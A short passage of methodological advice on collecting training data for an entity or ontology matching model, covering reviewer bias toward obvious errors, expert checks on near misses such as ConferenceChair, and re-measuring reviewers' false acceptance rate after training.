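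The easiest training data to collect are also biased towards obvious errors, because the matches that non-experts reject are mostly ones that look odd to them. Qiang and colleagues describe a procedure in which clearly false matches can go straight into the training data, but related ones like ConferenceChair must be checked first. A team that never does this check will train its model to avoid the errors that reviewers already catch.

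Expert time is best spent on near misses and on errors that passed an earlier review. After training, the team should measure its reviewers' false acceptance rate again on wrong matches from the new model, because the old rate was based on a different mix of errors.
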